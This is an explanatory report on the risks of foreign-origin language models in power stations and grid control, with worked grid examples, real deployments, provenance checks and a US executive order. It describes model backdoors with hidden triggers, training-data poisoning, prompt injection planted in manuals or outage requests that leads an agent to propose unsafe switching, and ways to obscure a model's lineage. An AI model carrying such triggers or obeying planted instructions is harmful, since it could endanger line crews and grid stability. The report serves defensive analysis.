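# Extra safeguards for foreign-origin AI models in power stations and grid control

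## How power systems are controlled and where language models enter

A foreign-origin AI model is one whose developer, weights (the numbers that training produces), hosting or updates fall under the jurisdiction of a state other than the operator's. A Chinese model is therefore foreign-origin in an American power station, and so is an American model in a European one. Power companies now use large language models, which read and write text, in offices, in some power stations and in at least one grid control centre. Companies sometimes choose the model themselves and sometimes buy a product that already contains one, in which case they may not know where the model came from.

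Most current uses of AI in power systems are modest. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes utilities that use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, and reports that outputs nobody can audit are limiting wider use. The harm a faulty model could do depends largely on how closely it is connected to the machinery, so this section describes the machinery first.

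### Balance, frequency and the N-1 rule

Because power lines store no electricity, generators and storage must at every moment supply what customers are using plus what the lines lose as heat. Operators must also plan that balance hours, days and years ahead. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, quoted in Power Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, says there are billions of plausible future scenarios and that operators examine only a handful, which partly explains the interest in AI.

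Grid frequency shows whether electricity supply matches demand. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* explains that most electricity on the American grid comes from rotating machines designed to hold 60 hertz (50 in Europe and China). When customers draw more than the generators produce, the missing energy comes out of the spinning machines, which slow down, and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up and raises the frequency.

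When a large power station fails, the grid has to respond within seconds. Take a 60-hertz grid with 50 gigawatts of generators, each storing in its rotation four seconds' worth of its full output. If a 1-gigawatt station drops out, the frequency starts to fall at 60 × 1 / (2 × 4 × 50), or 0.15 hertz per second. With no response, it would reach 59.5 hertz in a little over three seconds, and at about that level automatic devices in much of North America start cutting off customers. Normally, the speed governors on other generators respond within seconds. Software in the control centre then adjusts generator output every few seconds, and human dispatchers deal with what remains over the following minutes. A language model that needs several seconds to write a paragraph is too slow for the fast part of this response. Its possible uses are in the slower work of planning outages, studying what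 might go wrong and preparing orders.

Much of that slower work serves the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N large elements in service (lines, transformers, generators) to stay within its limits after losing any one of them. Suppose a city draws 1,200 megawatts over two identical lines, each able to carry 1,000. Each line carries 600, but if one fails, the other has to carry 1,200, a fifth more than its limit. So before anything fails, the dispatcher asks a generator inside the city to produce 200 megawatts more and a distant one to produce 200 less. Supply still equals demand, and the lines now carry 500 each, so either could carry the full 1,000 if the other failed. Changing generators' output to keep flows within limits is called redispatch. Dispatchers do it all the time, although it costs money because the generator in the city is usually more expensive.

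An operator who neglects the rule risks a cascade. An overloaded line heats up and sags until it touches a tree or trips its protection. Its power immediately shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. In August 2003, three high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees in less than forty minutes, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. A software fault had already disabled the alarms in the utility's control room. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

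Excessive voltage can also cause a cascade, as it did in the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, has reconstructed the event second by second. At 12:33:17, wind and solar plants producing 928 megawatts disconnected in five Spanish provinces. Two seconds later, the frequency was falling and the peninsula was losing synchronization with the rest of the continental grid. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic devices cut off customers in both countries as designed, but this did not help, because shedding load supports frequency and tends to raise voltage further. According to Digital Substation, the cascade lasted roughly 90 seconds and cut off 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, all of the load in both countries. Restoration took 16 hours in Spain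 and 12 in Portugal.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports that the expert panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control. More spinning mass would not have kept Iberia synchronised, according to passages from the final report quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*. So a remedy that suits one emergency can be useless or harmful in another, and an order can sound plausible and still be unsafe. Even a correct calculation can mislead. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a power-flow calculation gives a grid's steady-state voltages and line loadings. It cannot establish that the grid will settle again after a disturbance.

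### From the control room to the breaker

Suppose a dispatcher wants to open a circuit breaker, a switch that can interrupt full current, in the yard of a power station. She selects the breaker in the energy management system (EMS), the control-room software operators use to monitor and direct a transmission grid. The software confirms the selection, and she confirms the command. The command crosses the utility's own communications network to the plant control system, which station staff use to run the site. Interlocks there block certain dangerous combinations of switch positions. The command then goes to a field controller, a small rugged computer wired to the equipment, and from there, in many modern installations, through a protection relay to the breaker. In the breaker, a coil releases a spring that pulls the contacts apart.

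An order to change a generator's output takes a similar route. The EMS sends a new target in megawatts, and the plant's controllers move the valves that admit steam, gas or water.

The protection relay can also act without a command from a person or the EMS. It measures current and voltage continuously and opens the breaker within a few hundredths of a second when the readings indicate a fault. But the relay protects only one piece of equipment, and the interlocks protect only one site. None of these lower-level devices calculates whether opening a healthy line will overload another one 200 kilometres away, so an unwise but correctly formed command from a higher level of the control system will usually go through.

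Engineers commonly diagram these systems using the Purdue model, which divides industrial networks into layers. Researchers at Purdue University developed it for factories in the early 1990s.

| Level | What sits there | In a power company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Physical equipment | Breakers, turbines, valves, sensors |
| 1 | Devices that act on equipment directly | Field controllers, protection relays |
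| 2 | Supervision of one plant or area | Plant control system and its operator screens |
| 3 | Operations across a site or a grid | EMS, outage scheduling, stores of past measurements |
| 4 and 5 | Business systems | Document archives, purchasing, email, links to the internet |

Levels 0 to 3 make up the operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Many companies put a buffer zone between Levels 3 and 4 so that no office computer communicates directly with a control computer. These levels fit a grid less neatly than a factory because one EMS directs hundreds of sites. Some diagrams place the EMS at Level 2. Wherever it is placed, measurements mostly flow up and commands flow down.

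Safety instrumented systems are deliberately separate from this ladder. A safety instrumented system brings equipment to a safe state when a dangerous limit is reached, for instance by shutting off steam to a turbine that spins too fast. It has its own sensors, logic and often valves. If it shared them with the plant control system, one fault could both cause the danger and disable the protection against it. The same reasoning applies to any software a company adds. If a language model can neither change the safety system's settings nor feed it readings, the system will still shut off the steam even when the model gives bad advice.

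### Weights, hosting and agents

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly small program that uses them to compute the next piece of text. Training sets the weights. An engineer can work out what a conventional control program will do by reading it line by line, but nobody can do that with a file of weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller body of chosen text, such as a utility's own procedures. It adjusts the existing weights rather than replacing them, so a Chinese model that an American firm has fine-tuned is still a foreign-origin model and may still behave in ways that its first developer trained into it.

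A hosted model runs on a supplier's machines, and the user reaches it over a network. The supplier sees the text that users send, can change the model overnight and can switch it off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines, if need be with no outside connection at all. (The download rarely includes the training data, so "open" does not mean that the buyer can see what the model learned from.)

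People often confuse these two cases. In the Power Magazine commentary *DeepSeek Launch Should Prompt AI Security Reviews Across the Nuclear Industry*, Trey Lauderdale, whose company sells AI software to nuclear plants, warns that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 could learn from plant data. That is a fair worry with a hosted model, since the supplier may keep what users type and train on it later. But a downloaded copy does not learn from being used, because its weights stay the same until someone trains it again. Lauderdale does say that companies can host a version of R1 internally, and he wants a rigorous review before any of them does so.

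On its own, a language model only produces text. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes the two additions that matter most in practice, retrieval and tools. With retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages in a set of documents and the model composes its answer from them. With tools, the model's output can start other software, such as a calculation, a database query or a command. An agent is a language model connected to tools through which it can act, so what it can do depends on which tools it has. An agent with only a search tool can give a wrong answer, while one with a tool that writes to the EMS can also open a breaker.

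### What companies have actually installed

The best-documented case in a power station is Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California. According to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025), its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, bought eight high-end Nvidia processors to run Neutron Enterprise, a document assistant from Atomic Canyon. The software runs at the plant with no cloud access. At first it searched only public Nuclear Regulatory Commission documents. The company planned to add the plant's own procedures and reports in the third quarter of 2025, and expected to save much of the 15,000 hours a year that staff spend searching. Neutron finds documents and briefly summarizes them, and an executive at the utility said it was not a "decision-maker".

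The Markup notes that summaries can be wrong but do not alter the underlying documents. That is partly reassuring, but a technician who trusts a wrong summary can still do the wrong job. Atomic Canyon has since begun selling a related assistant to the whole American nuclear fleet. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* names Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, among the companies that tried it early. The article also quotes Atomic Canyon as saying that Neutron itself now connects to a station's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records.

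The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid, has gone further into control-room work with Genie, a tool that handles outage requests. When a plant or line owner asks to take equipment out of service, someone has to check that the grid can run without it. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote at the pilot stage that Genie would draw on past requests, operating procedures and public price data to flag anomalies and recommend next steps. Operators would keep the final decision. They compare Genie's technology to the model behind ChatGPT but don't name the model it uses.

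Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that Genie was in production by mid-2026. Each night it goes through more than 500 of the next day's outage requests in under eight minutes. Other agents answer questions about procedures, with citations, and watch critical outages for new problems. Khuhro, a senior executive at OATI, the company that makes Genie, gives its speed but not its error rate. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* explains that the models run in OATI's own data centres, which already held the grid operator's data. Genie works at Level 3 of the Purdue model, next to the EMS, and none of these accounts describes a path from it to a breaker.

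In China the models are domestic. Xiao reports in *China's state energy actors embrace DeepSeek AI to accelerate digital transformation* that Longyuan Power, a state-owned renewable energy company, runs DeepSeek-R1 privately on its own platform, where the model can retrieve production data and technical documents. Staff can ask it questions or have it draft an inspection work order for a solar plant. In February 2025, China Southern Power Grid announced a local installation of DeepSeek. Xiao adds that the company has used it to optimise power dispatch, but does not say what the model may read or change there. That claim deserves some caution, partly because Meng and colleagues, who work at the same company's research institute, write that the research agents they propose should not make grid-operating decisions.

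China Daily (2025) describes Qihang, an assistant used closer to live operation. It alerts dispatchers to anomalies and prepares work tickets on the local distribution grid in Jiaxing. A dispatcher says it cut the time spent looking up information by 30 percent. The article calls Qihang AI-powered but does not say that it contains a language model, so this account is weak evidence about language models.

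Research prototypes are more ambitious. In NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a US national laboratory presents eGridGPT, which combines language models with a simulated copy of the grid to advise control-room operators, for example when 1,000 alarms arrive in an hour. Khuhro reports that researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have designed agents that look for overloads, call conventional power-flow programs and re-run the N-1 analysis on their own recommendations.

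*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes the prototype closest to real switching. When a utility shuts off lines to prevent wildfires, the remaining lines may overload. Opening one more line can sometimes relieve them by changing how power divides among the rest. The language model is fine-tuned to imitate the switching choices of a conventional optimisation program that uses a simplified approximation of power flow. It only proposes plans, which existing grid software can then verify.

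### Two running examples

Two invented cases will serve from here on.

Example A is a document assistant at an American power station, much like the one at Diablo Canyon except that it uses a Chinese open-weight model. The model runs on the station's own servers, on the business side of the buffer zone. It can read equipment manuals, maintenance procedures, drawings and past work orders, but it cannot alter records, order parts or reach the plant control system. When a fitter asks how tightly to bolt a pump coupling, the assistant returns the relevant page with a two-line summary, so the fitter still has the correct figure if the summary gets it wrong.

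Example B is an agent in the control room of a European transmission company. It is part of a supplier's product and uses an American model. It is allowed to read a current snapshot of the grid from the EMS, the outage schedule, forecasts and the company's procedures, and to run a power-flow program. It uses these to draft redispatch orders and switching orders. A switching order is a written sequence for opening and closing breakers, and a mistake in it can put voltage on a line where a crew is working. On the evening when the city's two lines are carrying 1,200 megawatts, the agent might propose moving 200 megawatts of generation, or opening a third line to steer power elsewhere. The agent cannot send its draft to equipment. The draft appears on the dispatcher's screen, and she can edit, reject or issue it.

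Example B therefore has wider duties than Genie but fewer powers than an automatic controller. The company did not choose the model and does not yet know where it runs or who can change it.

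## How the stakes change the threat model

Suppose an electricity retailer uses the American model from Example B to answer customers' billing questions. The retailer's copy and the transmission company's copy have the same weights, and therefore the same weaknesses. Their threat models still differ. (A threat model is an account of who might cause harm, by what means and with what result.)

The retailer's likely attacker is a criminal who wants refunds or customers' personal details. He gives up when the attack costs more than it earns, so fairly ordinary defences work. Each success earns him one refund, so he has to repeat the trick, which gets him noticed. If every copy of the chatbot fails on the same morning, customers wait on the phone. Staff have hours to notice mistakes and can fix most of them with a payment and an apology, although nobody can recall leaked personal data.

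The control room may face a foreign state that wants a way to disrupt the grid in a crisis and does not need to profit from the attack. Such an attacker can wait years, choose when to act, and needs to succeed only once. Copies of the same model at other companies may fail at the same time. Dispatchers may then have minutes or seconds to respond. They can quickly close a wrongly opened breaker while the grid is still running, but restoring a collapsed grid takes hours, and replacing a destroyed high-voltage transformer can take more than a year.

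Example A falls between these cases. A wrong summary from the document assistant cannot black out a region, but the manuals and drawings it reads are more useful to a patient attacker than a customer's bill would be.

### Attackers who can afford to wait

Poland provides the clearest recent example of sabotage. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, a national computer emergency team, describes attacks on 29 December 2025 against at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. The attacks came during snowstorms and freezing weather. The report compares them to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

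The farms kept generating electricity but lost contact with the companies that run the local distribution grids. At the large plant, security software blocked a program designed to erase the plant's data. Someone had begun exploring that plant's network in the spring, but CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same intruder carried out the December attack.

The attackers did more damage at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that they spent a week on reconnaissance, then stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system. The operators restored both quickly and no customer lost heat. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant at first blamed their engineers for the stoppage. Investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened.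 An agent's harmful advice would be even easier to mistake for an honest error.

Experts disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure overlapped with that of a group called Static Tundra. According to The Hacker News (2026), analysts link this group to Russia's Federal Security Service, but the security companies ESET and Dragos attribute the attack, with moderate confidence, to a different group.

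The case provides little evidence about the safety of language models in power systems, because the attackers got in through poorly protected network equipment. They probably used a language model themselves, since CERT Polska judges that one wrote most of a data-erasing script found in the investigation.

Spying can take longer still. In August 2026, American authorities seized internet domains that QTFY, a Chinese state-sponsored group, used to run its hacking tools. The group's victims included the Department of Energy, NASA and the Federal Reserve, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms Operated and Used by China State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026). The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* dates the intrusions back to 2018 and reports that a court affidavit also lists power companies among the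 victims.

There is little public evidence about those power companies. A summary of the official warning from the NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, lists telecommunications and local government among the targeted sectors, but not power. An outside expert quoted in Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign* sees signs of "classic espionage" in the campaign's length and the evidence of data theft. The Record mentions neither a power cut nor a language model.

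The case shows that Chinese military and intelligence agencies will pay for stolen data and access, which makes data leakage a realistic concern. It does not show that China alters the models its companies publish, because breaking into a network is a different operation from changing a model's training.

### How little time operators may have

The Iberian blackout of April 2025 shows how fast a grid can fail without an attacker. ENTSO-E (2026) lists neither a cyberattack nor a language model among the causes.

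ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) puts the first major loss of generation at 12:32:57. Within 24 seconds, the last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Spain still had unused shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage. These are large coils that absorb the reactive power that pushes voltage up, and operators had connected about 58 percent of their capacity by 12:32. Operators had to switch in the rest manually, and there was no time. A dispatcher could not have carefully reviewed an agent's draft order in those 24 seconds either.

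In the half hour before the blackout, the French and Spanish operators used a procedure they had agreed in advance to damp power oscillations across the grid. The procedure worked but raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range. Digital Substation reports that the operators' calculations showed the grid was N-1 secure throughout the morning. So an order can achieve its purpose, and the grid can pass its standard check, while the operators move closer to a limit they are not watching. An agent that proposes orders would face the same difficulty, and the blackout doesn't show whether it would do better or worse than the people on duty.

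### Sixty small plants and one shared model

A single 50-megawatt plant hardly matters to a grid that serves most of a continent. Sixty of them together produce 3,000 megawatts, which is the sudden loss that continental Europe plans for. According to a document published by ARERA (2025), the Italian energy regulator, the fastest reserve, made up of generators and batteries that respond automatically to frequency, must be able to contain a "reference incident" of 3,000 megawatts, whether a loss or a surplus. The figure comes from a European Union regulation.

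ENTSO-E's *Explanatory Note for FCR Dimensioning* says that a reserve of this size has been enough in the recent past. The operators may hold a different amount today, because on 18 December 2025 they amended their article on sizing the reserve (ENTSO-E, *SAFA Policy on Load Frequency Control and Reserves*, 2025).

The earlier formula for falling frequency shows the difference in scale. Take a 50-hertz grid with 300 gigawatts of generators running, each with four seconds of stored energy. Losing one 50-megawatt plant lowers the frequency by about a thousandth of a hertz per second, which is too little to stand out from normal fluctuations. Losing sixty lowers it by about 0.06 hertz per second and uses up the whole reserve. If another large generator then fails for an unrelated reason, the reserve is too small. Automatic devices could still prevent a blackout by cutting off some customers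 to keep the rest supplied.

A loss of less than 3 gigawatts can also be dangerous. The three major trips that ENTSO-E lists at the start of the Iberian cascade were 355, 727 and 928 megawatts, a total of 2,010. Smaller generators were disconnecting as well, but the main problem was rising voltage, which the 3-gigawatt frequency reserve does not correct.

In normal circumstances, sixty separate plants would almost never fail together. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of tripping in any given hour, independently of the others, the chance that all sixty trip in the same hour is 1 in 1,000^60, or 1 in 10^180. This independence makes the N-1 rule reasonable.

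Plants that would otherwise fail independently can fail together if they share a model. If all sixty plants run the same model and it reacts badly to the same input, the chance that they fail together is roughly the chance that the input reaches all of them. Engineers call the simultaneous failure of several systems from one shared cause a common-mode failure. *SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), warns that a compromised AI supply chain can create this risk across otherwise independent organizations. The risk applies to honest mistakes as well as sabotage, and to domestic models as well as foreign ones. If the model is foreign, one foreign government could also influence every copy.

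The model must also be able to affect the plants. Sixty copies of the document assistant in Example A could all give the same wrong answer without affecting the grid. The 3-gigawatt loss requires either sixty models that can change a plant's output themselves or sixty operators who follow the same bad advice at about the same time. Buying from several suppliers does not necessarily help, because their products may all contain the same model.

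The Polish attack was a partial common-mode failure without any AI inside the plants. The farms had the same makes of equipment, often with the factory passwords still in place, so the attackers could damage many sites in a day. CERT Polska reports that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time. But an attack on a product installed at several hundred sites might destabilize a grid.

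Chinese-made inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses, raise a similar concern in hardware. In May 2025, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that American specialists had taken apart some Chinese inverters and found communication devices that the product documents did not mention. Reuters did not name the manufacturers or establish how many inverters were affected. The devices may be there for maintenance, and their presence does not prove that anyone intended sabotage.

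The scale of Chinese supply is a concern whatever the purpose of those devices. *Securing the Modern Grid* (Culler, Stolworthy and colleagues, 2025) puts Chinese manufacturers' share of essential grid components, including inverters, batteries and control systems, at 70 to 90 percent. The inverter case therefore shows how a widely used foreign component could carry functions that its buyers don't know about. The comparison with language models is limited, because nobody can see a planted behaviour by opening a file of weights, the way a specialist can see a radio by opening an inverter.

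### Six routes to harm

Concern about a model being foreign can cover several different worries. The table lists six ways a model could cause harm and how foreign origin affects each. These effects are judgments based on how each kind of harm occurs, not measured rates.

| Route | Likelihood | Detection | Legal recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer plants behaviour, perhaps on a state's orders | Higher if that state is hostile | Harder, because the developer's staff and records are out of reach | Much weaker |
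| A third party poisons the training data | Little change | Harder if the developer will not cooperate | Little change, since the culprit is usually unknown |
| Someone hides instructions in text the model reads (prompt injection) | Little change | Little change if the operator keeps the logs | Little change |
| The model makes an ordinary error | Slightly higher if it knows little about local practice | No change | Weaker against the developer, unchanged against a domestic supplier |
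| Sensitive data leaks | Higher with foreign hosting | Harder, because any copying happens on the supplier's machines | Weaker |
| The supplier or its government withdraws the service | Higher | No change, since the loss is obvious | Weaker if a government ordered it |

People who object to a foreign model are usually worried about planted behaviour. One form is a backdoor, which stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. Researchers have created backdoors in experiments, and a hostile government may be able to order a developer under its jurisdiction to plant one. The operator's own government has little reason to sabotage its own grid, although a disloyal employee at a domestic company could also plant a backdoor. Foreign origin therefore matters a great deal for a model from a hostile state and much less for one from an ally.

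None of the four incidents is a public case of grid sabotage through a model's weights. This does not rule out such a case, particularly since the Polish plant at first mistook real sabotage for a contractor's error.

A saboteur might not choose this method. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot know who will install the model or what it will be allowed to do, and the company could lose customers worldwide if anyone discovered the backdoor. The attackers in the Polish case got a long way with factory passwords, which are much easier to use than a backdoor. On the other hand, a backdoor in a popular model needs no break-in at each site and could lie unused for years with almost no effort. An operator has to treat such a backdoor as possible but unproven, and its importance depends on what the model is allowed to do.

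Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data so that it learns unwanted behaviour. An attacker can do this without any connection to the developer. Developers in many countries train on text from the same public internet, so poisoned pages can end up in both American and Chinese models. An attacker could also corrupt the procedures a utility uses for fine-tuning, in which case the original model's origin makes no difference. Suspected poisoning is easier to investigate if the developer shares its training records. A foreign developer may refuse, but many domestic developers also keep their training data secret.

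In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. This can happen even when the model itself is sound. The instructions could be in a pump supplier's manual in Example A, or in a note attached to another company's outage request in Example B.

Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case, much like Example B, in which each step is fairly ordinary. An attacker compromises a document source or a model update, and a transmission company's assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The operator, tired and short of time, accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure. Other tools reuse the same false information, which delays recovery. If the attacker used a document, replacing a foreign model with a domestic one would not remove the danger, although some models may resist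 instructions planted in documents better than others.

Ordinary errors can happen without an attacker. If the agent in Example B makes 200 proposals a day and 1 in 10,000 is wrong, it averages one error every 50 days, or about seven a year. If the dispatcher catches nine out of ten, a wrong order gets past her about once every 500 days. If all 40 of ENTSO-E's member companies used such an agent at the same rate, they would receive a combined total of about four wrong proposals every five days.

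An error rate that a retailer would happily accept in a chatbot may be too high for a control room, depending on what the errors are. Many would be harmless or obviously absurd, but a mistake in a switching order could kill someone on a line crew. Foreign origin may raise the error rate a little if the model learned mostly from documents that use another country's terms and operating rules. A low average error rate also doesn't protect against planted behaviour, because a saboteur can choose the day when the grid is under most strain, whereas random errors fall mostly on ordinary days.

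The risk of a data leak depends mainly on where the model runs. If the agent in Example B sends what it reads to a hosted model abroad, the supplier receives an up-to-date guide to the grid's weak points, and the supplier's government may be able to demand a copy. The transmission company might never find out. A downloaded model on an isolated server can't send data to its supplier, whatever country it comes from, though the software around it still needs checking because it may have its own network connection. Leaks are also unusually hard to repair in this industry, because a company can't move its substations the way it can change a stolen password.

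Legal recourse is often weaker than a buyer expects, even against a domestic developer. Licences for open-weight models usually disclaim liability, whichever country the developer is in. Suing a foreign developer is harder because the buyer must obtain evidence and enforce any judgment abroad, and a foreign state can often claim immunity. But an operator that buys the model as part of a product has a contract with the product's supplier. For most operators, a domestic supplier's written promise to take responsibility for the model is therefore more useful than a theoretical right to sue the model's developer.

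Withdrawal of service is the risk European operators of American models are most likely to overlook, because it requires no hostility towards the grid. The US government could change an export rule, or the developer could retire the model or go bankrupt. Domestic suppliers discontinue products too, but a foreign supplier is also subject to another government, whose orders may excuse it from its contract. An operator that has downloaded the model can keep running it, but may lose updates and support. If the model is hosted, the agent in Example B stops working. The dispatcher would notice immediately, and the harm would depend on whether she and her colleagues could still draft the evening's orders without it.

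## Tracing a model's origin and checking what the law allows

The transmission company in Example B bought a finished product and does not know whose weights it contains. American buyers may be in the same position more often than they realise. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60 percent of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models in August 2026, and most of those were Chinese. American models accessed over a network can cost up to 30 times as much.

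OpenRouter's customers can easily switch models to save money, so they may favour cheap ones more than other buyers do. On the other hand, OpenRouter's records do not include the use of models that companies download and run privately. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated jointly with the House select committee on China, found that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track. The committees studied Airbnb, DoorDash and the programming software maker Anysphere, so their findings do not show how common these models are in power companies.

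### The origin record

Before testing a model, an operator should get a written origin record from its supplier, with six entries that each give a name and a jurisdiction. The best-documented case to practise on is Composer 2, a model from outside the power industry. Anysphere released it in March 2026 for its programming tool Cursor, without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

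| Entry | Composer 2 | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI | China |
| Later fine-tuning | Anysphere | United States |
| Models it was distilled from | Public accounts do not say | Unknown |
| Training data | No full public list | Unknown |
| Host | Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies | United States |
| Update supplier | Anysphere for the product, Moonshot for any newer base | United States and China |

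Outsiders discovered the base model. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* credits a developer who found the name "kimi-k2p5" in an identifier that Cursor's servers sent back, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's own employees. A co-founder of Cursor then called the failure to mention the base model "a miss". Finding it took no sophisticated test, but only because Cursor had left the identifier in place. A supplier that wanted to hide the base model could have changed the identifier.

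An Anysphere employee said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Anysphere's own training. The model's origin cannot be divided in the same proportions, because the share of computing does not measure how much of the base model's behaviour survived. A backdoor may survive further training if its trigger never comes up.

If an American supplier built a maintenance assistant the same way, ran it in an American data centre and sold it to a power station, the risks of a data leak or a withdrawn service would be mostly domestic, but the risk of planted behaviour would still trace back to China. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate. The Hindustan Times article *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports this statement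 and paraphrases John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee, as saying that risks remain even when a company runs the models on its own machines.

Distillation means training one model on another's output, and it can leave a model with mixed origins that its name doesn't show. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek took Llama weights from the American company Meta and fine-tuned them on answers generated by its own R1 model. The resulting model has an American base but learned to reason from a Chinese model's output, so an operator that recorded only the base would miss the Chinese contribution.

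Jurisdiction depends on who controls a computer as well as where it is. China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work. Under the American CLOUD Act, a court can order an American provider to hand over data it controls even if the data are stored abroad. The company in Example B should therefore write both "Germany" and "United States" beside an American cloud provider's data centre in Frankfurt.

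The record needs a date because the answers change. For example, SpaceX has bought Anysphere since Composer 2 came out. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* suggests that a buyer should also check whether any executable files come with the weights and whether the licence allows the planned use.

### What the evidence can prove

A supplier's record can be wrong because the supplier lied or because its own supplier misled it. Operators can check the record against five kinds of evidence.

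A component list, often called a software bill of materials, itemises what a product contains and is the easiest way to discover that two products from different companies rely on the same model. But the supplier writes the list, and the operator cannot tell from it whether something is missing or whether the model named is the one running. The list for Composer 2 could have read "Composer 2, Anysphere", which is accurate but omits the model it was built on.

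A file hash is a short number calculated from the whole contents of a file. With the common SHA-256 method, changing a single digit anywhere in the weights gives a completely different hash. If the hash of the operator's copy matches the one the developer published, the two files are identical and nobody altered the copy on the way. Uren reports that DoorDash told the committees it checks model files this way and permits "only secure file formats". The format matters because some files can run hidden code when a computer opens them, while others hold only numbers.

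A matching hash does not prove that the developer's original was harmless. Hashes also cannot be used to tell whether two models are related, because even slight fine-tuning changes the hash entirely. With a hosted model, the operator has no file to check.

A digital signature links the hash to a signer. The developer signs with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. The operator can then confirm that someone with the secret key signed this exact file, but not whether the signer trained the model or took it from someone else, or whether a thief was using the key. In 2020, Russian intelligence inserted malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, an American software company, before the company signed it. Thousands of customers installed the update, which had a valid signature.

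A warranty is a supplier's contractual promise, for instance that the product contains no weights from a named country. It gives the supplier a financial reason to investigate its own suppliers, and it gives the operator a claim if the promise is false. It does not prove where the weights came from, because a supplier can make the promise in good faith and be wrong.

Lineage tests examine the model directly. An operator that has the files for both the product and a suspected base model can calculate the correlation between their corresponding weights, which is near 1 when the two sets of values rise and fall together and near 0 when they are unrelated. If fine-tuning changes each weight by a random amount, typically one-twentieth the size of the weights, the correlation is 1/√(1 + 0.05²), or about 0.999. Even if the changes were as large as the weights, it would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. For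 two unrelated sets of a million weights, chance alone would typically give about 0.001, so a relationship can remain visible after a lot of further training.

Someone who wants to hide the relationship can reorder the model's internal units, which scrambles the comparison without changing what the model does. A careful tester can sometimes undo the reordering. Distilling the model into a new set of weights defeats the comparison altogether. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that companies routinely fine-tune, distil and quantise models (quantising stores each weight with fewer digits, to save memory) until their origin is unclear.

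If the model is hosted, the tester can only compare its answers with those of models it may be related to. That is weaker evidence, since models trained on similar text, or on each other's output, may give similar answers. Results can also be disputed. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared model weights and claimed that Huawei had derived one of its models from Alibaba's Qwen, which Huawei denied.

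A lineage test can only find relatives that the tester chose to compare, and a positive result proves ancestry but doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. For the company in Example B, the most useful combination would be a component list backed by a warranty, a hash and signature for each file, and a lineage test against the most popular open-weight models. If the supplier won't let anyone examine the weights, the company should mark the model's entry "unverified", even if the supplier has a good reputation.

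### Executive Order 14421

Once an American operator knows where its model came from, it has to find out whether the law allows it to use the model. The most relevant federal measure is the executive order of 26 August 2026, numbered 14420 in early accounts and 14421 in the published text. The order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026), relies mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order Regarding Bulk Power System Equipment* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that the order is not an immediate blanket ban.

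Section 2(a) covers transactions begun after 26 August in which somebody under American jurisdiction acquires, imports, transfers or installs "foreign-produced bulk-power system electric equipment" and a foreign country or national has an interest in the property. The order prohibits such a transaction only if the Secretary of Energy has determined that it meets both parts of a test.

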